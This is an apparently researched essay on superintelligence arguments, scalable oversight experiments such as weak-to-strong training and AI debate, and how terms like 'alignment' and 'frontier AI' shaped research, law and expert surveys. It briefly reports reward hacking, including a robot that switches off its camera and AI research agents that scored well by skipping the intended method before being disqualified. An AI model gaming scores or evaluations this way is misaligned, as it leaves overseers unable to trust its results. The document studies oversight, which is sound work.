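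To be dangerous, a machine also needs only more power than whoever opposes it, not unlimited power. The emus survived, but people have wiped out many other species without trying to. Hawking could have asked someone to lift the cat, and a machine could similarly pay people to do what it can't. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people can refuse the money or pass laws against taking it. The argument is then mostly about how well institutions would withstand such a machine.

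Another reply is that security engineers also prepare for a very strong adversary. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have designed ciphers assuming that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. They don't have to believe such an enemy exists, because a cipher that is secure against it will also be secure against weaker ones.

This is a good defence of studying extremely capable machines, but a weaker one of studying unlimited machines. Cryptographers usually assume that the enemy's computing power is limited. Without that assumption, perfect secrecy requires a random key as long as the message, which is impractical for most purposes. Similarly, assuming an unlimited machine rules out almost every safeguard except giving it the right goals, even ones that would work against a machine that was merely much better than people.

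### Supervising a machine that knows more

The worry that people could not judge a superintelligence's work has led to many experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems when people can't easily evaluate what they do. The phrase did not originate with superintelligence. Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for cases in which checking takes too many resources to do often, with a cleaning robot as one example.

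*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares three approaches. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges. In recursive reward modelling, trained evaluators take over some of the judging. In process supervision, an evaluator checks each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer.

OpenAI's Superalignment team tried something different. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the team's first paper, described people as "weak supervisors" of future machines. Nobody could yet test people supervising a superhuman machine, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as the supervisor:

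1. They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find the ceiling, the best it could be expected to do.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

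PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right, the student 72 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0.

| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as commonsense reasoning | Often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
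| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each on labels from the one before |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the human ratings |

The student models nearly always outperformed their teachers, probably because they already had much of the ability and the teachers' labels only had to bring it out. But results were worst for predicting human preferences, which was the task closest to alignment because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without new methods, training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

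They also gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, and so might copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also probably seen people do similar tasks in its training data, whereas a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

### What newer experiments found

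Follow-up work found limits to the method. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, tried several changes to it, but only the reward for confidence showed possible signs of helping consistently. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical bounds on the student's errors. The student needs a good enough teacher, and with too much training it starts to learn the teacher's mistakes.

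In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents work on the problem, as its *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes. Two human researchers first spent seven days adapting earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 percent. Their best method recovered 94 percent on mathematics but only 47 percent on coding. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that one of the agents' methods improved the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point, which could have been chance.

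The 97 percent figure needs some caution even for the small models. Calculating the PGR requires the correct answers, and the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a scoring program that had those answers. Nobody supervising a superhuman machine would have them. Some agents also found ways to score well without using the teacher, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applied AI agents to ten known problems, including deception and flattery. An agent used only about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on those problems. According to the paper, this does not directly apply to overall alignment, because the agents worked on and measured only those ten problems.

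Debate has had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Human judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which defended the wrong answer in half the cases, did not help them.

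Weaker AI judges mostly did not benefit. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. These results matter for companies that want to use AI to supervise AI because people can't read every transcript.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of the variation. The study used programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. A critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. To help, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of summarising them. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing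 measurable.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), however, found that a weak model can improve a stronger one by criticising its answers, and that this worked better than having the weak model supply the answers.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) modelled four kinds of contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. The overseer's estimated chance of success fell as the gap in ability widened, though overseers did best in debate. Results like these can guide the supervision of a machine that is somewhat better than its overseers, but they give little reason to expect the same methods to work on a machine of unlimited ability.

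### What a proof checker can judge

AI now produces mathematics that most reviewers could not check by reading it. A proof checker such as Lean can still verify a proof once someone has written it in the checker's formal language. A small program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the test works regardless of the author's ability or motives. People only have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and that the assumptions are acceptable.

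A machine can far outperform people at a task and still produce work they can judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who checks one model's answers without seeing how the model works. The guarantee against accepting a false claim depends on how often a check lets one through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 30 and 10 percent, each round misses a false claim at most 40 percent of the time, and five independent rounds all miss it at most about 1 percent of the time. But more rounds don't help if the same misunderstanding spoils every round.

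Most fields have no equivalent of Lean. Software has tests, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Medicine has clinical trials, which can be reliable but take years. Elasky and colleagues list creative writing and experimental design among the tasks that are hard to check automatically, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* makes a similar point about open-ended work by AI agents. Economic policy is even harder to check, because nobody can see what would have happened under a different policy.

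Alignment research mostly lacks such a judge too. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training as the research problem for its agents because success had a single, objective measure, and it acknowledged that most alignment problems are less clear-cut. It also warned that AI systems doing research might one day produce "alien science" that people can't verify. A proof checker can confirm a machine's theorem, but that doesn't show how the machine will behave when it gives advice or runs a company.

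The conclusion that only a machine's goals can make it safe is therefore too strong. People can use a proof from a machine they don't trust, but if they ask it to draft an economic policy, they depend much more on its goals. Even friendly goals might be friendly only to some people. Bostrom warned in 2003 that the makers of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves.

### "God-like AI"

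Scholars of religion have noted that a machine that can do almost anything sounds like a god. Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and others repeated a pattern from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a troubled world gives way to a perfect one and people receive new bodies. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied religious language about AI, such as the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", which some social media users apply to themselves.

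Some people in technology use this language deliberately. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the *Financial Times* that the abbreviation "AGI" failed to convey how enormous the change would be, so he used the term "God-like AI" instead. That June the British government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce. Although he had preferred the grander term, the taskforce went on to test existing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks.

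In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan describes the taskforce less favourably, as a body concerned with extreme, hypothetical risks. He compares the theory of superintelligence to medieval theology, calling the theory brilliant but disconnected from how AI developed. He also thinks its prophecies help AI companies present themselves as humanity's guardians while drawing attention away from present harms, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers. But he accepts that the abstract work clarified questions of control that later proved useful for policy. His criticism that the theory was disconnected from real AI applies better to MIRI's work on Löb's theorem than to the weak-to-strong experiments, which used OpenAI's own models and the data it used to train ChatGPT.

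Resembling a religion does not make an argument wrong. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed an early version of the big bang theory, and some physicists distrusted it partly because it sounded like the Creation. Astronomers settled the matter with observations. But if people find stories of doom and salvation compelling whether or not they are true, the fact that many believe in superintelligence is weaker evidence that it is coming.

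Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, are concerned that such stories may misdirect attention. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, is a charismatic threat and climate change is not, so people may worry too much about Skynet and too little about climate change. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) lists a similar "Distraction Argument" as one of three common objections to taking the risk of extinction seriously.

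This argument holds only if worry about AI displaces worry about other things. That is plausible for newspaper readers but less so for specialists, since an engineer who gave up studying debate between language models would probably do other AI work rather than switch to climate science. The argument also requires that people worry about AI more than its dangers warrant, and those who disagree about how dangerous AI is will probably also disagree about whether it is a distraction.

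## Terms chosen to redirect the research

Researchers, funders and governments have several times deliberately replaced a term for advanced AI or its risks. Each change can serve as a rough test of whether the choice of term affects research, because it has a date, a definition and usually a stated reason.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

In 2001, Yudkowsky's institute defined Friendly AI as the study of how to get machines that can plan in the real world to benefit people and not harm them. By 2014 the subject was becoming an established field, and both MIRI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted a new name for it. Neither liked Bostrom's phrase, "the control problem".

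It is unclear who proposed the term "alignment". In the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one participant remembers Russell suggesting it to MIRI, but another asked Russell, who said he had not coined it. MIRI avoided "value alignment" because it didn't want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. Arbital's *AI alignment* compares the task to pointing a rocket in the right direction once somebody has built it.

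Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on October 23, 2014, but had switched to "aligned AI" by November 20. In the finished version, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". There is no sign that the new word changed the research. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 paper in the series "Open Problems in Friendly AI", had already addressed the agenda's problem of how a machine can trust a smarter successor.

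The meaning of "aligned" then narrowed. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to keep a system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators". A machine that served a cruel operator would be aligned in this sense but not in the 2014 one. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* argues that almost all technical work on alignment is about making AI do what somebody intends, whether or not that is good. It calls this "aimability" and the choice of good goals "goalcraft".

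MIRI narrowed its aim partly because its researchers had come to think that AI was advancing too quickly for anyone to work out humanity's ideal wishes in time, so the first powerful systems would need more modest goals. The word "alignment" may also have contributed, since a machine can be aligned with anything, whereas "friendly" suggests goodwill.

"Alignment" became widely used only later. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* follows its spread through a newsletter and an online forum in 2018 to an alignment team at OpenAI and papers from DeepMind. Funders used the word too. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano defined it for grant applicants as building AI that robustly advances human interests, but he limited the money to work on existential risk that would advance alignment more than AI in general. Someone trying to stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice might fit the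 definition, but the grant's conditions would exclude them whatever the field was called.

### "Accidents" without superintelligence

In June 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers tried to discuss the same dangers without superintelligence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI systems. They thought that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for this purpose and could lead to speculation that lacked precision. Their example was a robot that cleans an office, and it illustrated five problems:

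- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: it gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: it has to treat a lost phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but can't keep asking people which is which.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
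- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Readers of Bostrom would have recognized most of this. The broken vase is the paperclip problem on a small scale, because in both cases a machine destroys something that its goal doesn't mention. But a researcher can simulate a room with a vase in it and see which remedies fail.

For example, a designer might penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. The robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. A third idea is to limit the robot's influence, using a measure from information theory. By that measure, a button that cuts off power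 to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

Other researchers took up the problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark and describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated environments. In one, an agent has to reach a destination without making a change it can't undo.

The word "accidents" may have helped "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" find readers, because someone who thought superintelligence absurd could still work on how to stop a robot from knocking over a vase. However, the paper came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and their colleagues might have read it under any title.

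The one direct comparison of names involves a problem that MIRI's 2016 agenda called "inductive ambiguity identification". The agenda illustrated it with an old story about a neural network that was meant to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but learned to distinguish sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Taylor and colleagues noted that Amodei's group called a very similar problem "robustness to distributional change", and that the underlying technical challenge was the same. Machine-learning researchers still talk about distributional shift, while MIRI's name is rare. But researchers already used their term before 2016, so the comparison shows only that a problem is easier to adopt under a familiar name.

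The paper also set aside problems of privacy, security, fairness and the economy. Amodei and colleagues supported work on these but treated accidents as a separate class. AI safety and AI ethics research have stayed largely separate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety and ethics had almost equal numbers of papers, but over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two fields.

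Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers by keywords, so their two fields are partly defined by vocabulary. The split in co-authorship is still real, but differences in training, methods and priorities could produce it even if the word "accident" had no effect.

### Deep learning as the rival explanation

Researchers may have turned to experiments after 2016 simply because deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, had started to produce agents capable enough to experiment on. It is hard to study how a learning agent cheats if the available agents are too weak to find a way to cheat. DeepMind's programs learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen, and in March 2016 its AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world.

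Amodei and colleagues similarly thought that side effects and reward hacking might have received so little study because these problems mostly appear in complex environments and sophisticated agents. They expected the problems to matter more as reinforcement learning improved, environments became more complex and AI systems gained autonomy.

MIRI's agendas also support this explanation, since the research seems to have followed the technology rather than the terminology. When "alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" in late 2014, the research stayed the same. It changed between 2014 and 2016, while the term was still "alignment". The 2014 agenda had six topics, four of them about the theory of reliable agents, and MIRI insisted that theory should come before practice. The 2016 agenda had eight topics in machine learning, and Taylor and colleagues cited the Atari and Go results as part of their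 motivation. The comparison isn't clean, because different people wrote the two agendas and MIRI continued the older work as well.

In November 2016, Christiano used the term "prosaic AGI" for AI that can replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it from known methods, such as deep learning and reinforcement learning, with far more computing power. He put the chance that AGI would be built this way at more than 10 percent, and argued that alignment researchers should focus on this case because they could start work on it immediately.

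An obvious objection to work on prosaic AGI was that future AI might work quite differently, so the work would be wasted. Christiano replied that researchers lose only a limited amount by not knowing the design. If the most likely design has a 20 percent chance of being the right one, researchers who work only on that design have a 20 percent chance of doing useful work. Knowing the right design in advance would therefore make them at most five times as effective. He also thought their work mattered perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI came within 15 years, and that AI arriving that soon was much more likely to be prosaic AGI than AI arriving later.

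Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem is unsolvable, and that if this one was, people needed to know soon so they could agree not to build such systems. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* also records that he expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did.

Today's leading models are close to what he described, and most alignment research is now done on them. "Prosaic" was a good name for the assumption, but the success of deep learning would have pushed researchers towards these systems even without the term. It is less useful now that nearly everyone makes that assumption.

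Deep learning made experiments possible, but researchers still had to choose which ones to run. Ethics researchers used the same kinds of neural networks to study bias. Something besides deep learning must account for the different choices, such as the researchers' values, their funders or the way they described the problem.

### A term for choosing grants

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, introduced "transformative AI" as it made AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition gave three ways to qualify:

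- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks making up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, at a similar cost to people.
- AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main cause of such a transition.

Karnofsky chose the term "transformative AI" because he wanted something broader than AGI or superintelligence. A system that designed brilliant experiments but couldn't hold a conversation might never count as AGI, yet it could still transform the world. The broader definition also affected his forecast, because there were more ways to meet it. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more.

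The term "transformative AI" suggests too small a change because people call many ordinary products transformative, whereas "superintelligence" suggests almost unlimited ability. Open Philanthropy later published a note explaining how extreme a change it meant.

In a companion post, Karnofsky used the concept of transformative AI to set priorities. He put misuse and accidents first, and ranked unemployment and inequality lower because he expected them to develop gradually, be less extreme and receive more attention from others. The definition of transformative AI explicitly includes AI that could take over most jobs, so the lower ranking came from Open Philanthropy's existing preference for neglected problems and global catastrophes. The same reasoning would also have given low priority to the slow loss of human power that Kulveit and colleagues later described.

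Open Philanthropy says that it began funding this work partly because it thought AI could be transformative. The term "transformative" probably widened its view beyond machines that resemble human minds. Any further effect of the term is hard to judge because the new vocabulary, the technical advice and the money came from overlapping groups of people. Karnofsky's main technical advisers, Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were also writing about AI accidents at the time.

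### Terms for lawmakers

By 2023 governments wanted rules for the most capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models were hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse, and models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement that might include licences.

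The definition deliberately left out narrow systems. Researchers had used one such system, designed to discover drugs, to look for toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should deal with systems like this.

Before the international summit on AI safety in autumn 2023, Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of technology, complained that the British government had let industry set the agenda, and said that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the term's history, found earlier uses in 2018, several of them in Chinese news, with no particular suggestion of danger. It also records that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, for their new Frontier Model Forum, defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing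 models, which, read literally, excludes every existing model.

In *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) called for rejecting the term "frontier AI", partly because of its colonial associations. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) likewise pointed out that Americans had used the idea of open territory to excuse conquest and exploitation. The criticism of the metaphor is fair, but lawmakers have mostly used the term to impose duties on companies.

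California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on large frontier developers.

A fixed threshold fits the word "frontier" badly, because the frontier moves as models improve. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this objection and proposes regulating firms rather than individual models. California's law combines the two approaches. Tying danger to the frontier is also a problem, because a model that can help make a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out.

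The European Union chose the term "general-purpose AI". The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by intended use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring. A language model has no single intended use, so it didn't fit. The final Act covers models general enough to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Since August 2025, providers have had to document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider has further duties, such as testing it for dangers and reporting serious incidents.

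Anderljung and colleagues avoided the European term to prevent confusion, because frontier AI was a narrower class. The thresholds also differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is over the European threshold but not California's.

### Two alternatives to "AGI"

Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, chose "powerful AI" for his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because he found "AGI" imprecise and heavily associated with science fiction and hype. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer as a remote worker does, working alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

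Amodei's term "powerful AI" sounds more modest than "AGI", but his definition is stricter than most definitions of AGI. It also includes the system's speed and its ability to be copied, which most definitions leave out. He used the term mainly to discuss benefits such as curing diseases, then used it in a 2026 essay about dangers, including misuse and loss of control. So the term did not commit him to any particular research agenda.

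Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a larger change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They offered the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about its near future and advice on how to treat it. They used "normal" to mean that people could stay in control of AI, and that its largest effects would take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They still considered AI important, comparing it with electricity and the internet.

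"AI as Normal Technology" favours research on how AI spreads through the economy and how institutions can withstand accidents and misuse. It gives less weight to aligning a future superintelligence, and it opposes efforts to restrict powerful models to a few organisations. The phrase was popular enough that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor renamed their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, after it. But they had already made many of these arguments under the old title, and there is no good evidence yet that the phrase has led other researchers to work on new problems.

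### Two government institutes change their names

The British government body that tests advanced AI had four names in less than two years. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding, and became the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and took the name AI Security Institute in February 2025.

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) explain that safety usually concerns unintended harm, while security concerns deliberate attacks. For example, if noise on a line corrupts a message, a simple checksum will reveal the error. But an attacker who alters the message can also recompute the checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

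The government said the new name reflected a focus on crime and national security, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. The institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million for work that counts as safety research under Lin and colleagues' definitions. Before the change, the institute had already tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. The renaming therefore marked a modest shift in emphasis, and much of the work continued.

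In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said regulation and censorship had held innovators back. The centre kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies but gave more attention to foreign competitors. In September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation compared them with American models on ability and security, and measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives.

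In this case the instructions changed before the name did. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the institute's parent agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". The new administration had already decided what it wanted when the institute was renamed three months later.

### Names and definitions

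| Change | What it favoured | What it left out or ranked lower | Apparent effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendly AI" to "alignment", 2014 | Reliable pursuit of goals | Later, the question of which goals are good | None at first |
| "Accidents", 2016 | Five problems open to experiment | Misuse, fairness, extreme scenarios | Probably a wider audience, but deep learning mattered more |
| "Prosaic" AI, 2016 | Systems built with known methods | New theories of intelligence | Little beyond the argument itself |
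| "Transformative AI", 2016 | Large effects of any kind | Gradual economic harm | Some, by widening what a funder considered |
| "Frontier AI", 2023 | Highly capable general models | Dangerous narrow systems | Large where laws adopted a definition |
| "General-purpose AI", in the EU AI Act | Models with no single intended use | Models built for one task | Large, through legal duties |
| "Powerful AI", 2024 | Expert ability, speed and copying | Nothing obvious | None visible |
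| "Normal technology", 2025 | Adoption and resilience | Control of superintelligence | Not yet clear |
| British institute, 2025 | Crime and national security | Bias and free speech | A modest shift in emphasis |
| American institute, 2025 | Standards and foreign competition | Fairness and "safety" | The change of policy came first |

The definitions that governments wrote into law had the largest effects, and the choice of names contributed little. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had "frontier" in its title but used the plain phrase "covered model" for the systems it would regulate. If SB 53 had also used "covered model" and kept its own thresholds, the same companies would have the same duties.

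"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five research problems in terms of "accidents", so people who disliked talk of superintelligence could work on them without defending it. Nobody had to work on these problems, which makes the effect of the name easier to see than when a definition forces people to act. But the paper appeared three months after AlphaGo's victory, so the appeal of the word can't be separated from the excitement about the technology.

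## Measured effects of wording on experts, the public and research

Researchers can change one term in a survey and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible when a field or institute renames itself. Few have done this with the terms for advanced AI. Several of the best-known surveys instead compare different groups of people, or questions that differ in more than one way.

### A term meant to be neutral

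In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, asked experts when they expected "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term the two coined for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they avoided "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because terms already in circulation would associate the questionnaire with certain groups or opinions. They also avoided "human-level intelligence" because it tended to provoke resistance.

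The new term still left some difficulties. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

They sent the questionnaire to four groups, and 170 of 549 people replied:

| Group | Replies | Even chance of HLMI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of existential catastrophe |
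|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The figures for catastrophe are averages, and the other estimates are medians. All the groups read the same wording, so it can't explain why their answers differed. The AGI conferences probably attracted people who already expected a lot from AI. Almost half of the AGI conference group thought simulating a whole brain would be among the most useful routes to HLMI, while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group also supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which helps explain why the overall median was 2040 when the other three groups gave dates around 2050.

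The poll can't show whether "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) was more neutral than "AGI", because nobody received a version that said "AGI". Comparisons with earlier polls don't help much either. At a conference in 2006, 50 of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, whereas only seven of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said there would never be an even chance of HLMI. But the two polls had different respondents and described different machines.

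Müller and Bostrom also mention a poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. It asked computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, but most of the others called it substantial. That was more than twenty years before Gubrud wrote of artificial general intelligence, so some experts took the danger seriously without the term.

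### Every task and every job

The largest set of wording comparisons comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. AI Impacts had kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

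A surgeon's job consists of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should be possible to build machines for every job, and the two dates should be close. In three surveys they were decades apart:

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
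| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

To get these years, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. The results are not the median expert's prediction, although many people quote them that way. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

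Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The wording could explain it, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs. If so, the phrase "full automation of labor" might make little difference by itself. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same preliminary questions before both versions.

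The survey did isolate one effect of how it asked about dates, though this did not involve a change of label. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. For HLMI, the first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away, twice as long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also lists framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

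### Questions about extinction and safety

Other changes of wording had much less effect. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

- Whether future advances in AI would cause it: 47 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance.
- Whether they would cause it within the next hundred years: 41 percent did.
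- Whether people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it: 51 percent did.

Estimates were slightly higher for a disaster caused by loss of control than for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so should not be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

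The survey also tested whether researchers' support for "AI safety research" depended on which problems they associated with the term. Everyone read a definition with four examples, and half of the 2023 respondents also saw a fifth, about bias in AI. The extra example made no difference to support, and 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give such research a higher priority. This is one of the few direct tests of how a label's meaning affects researchers. However, it added only one example and measured general support, which could stay the same even if respondents had different research in mind.

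When the survey summarised Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But when it asked other respondents about "people's concerns" over future AI risks, 55 percent said that these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Both opinions could be right if the public worries about the wrong dangers. AI researchers may also take a specific argument more seriously than a general mention of other people's fears.

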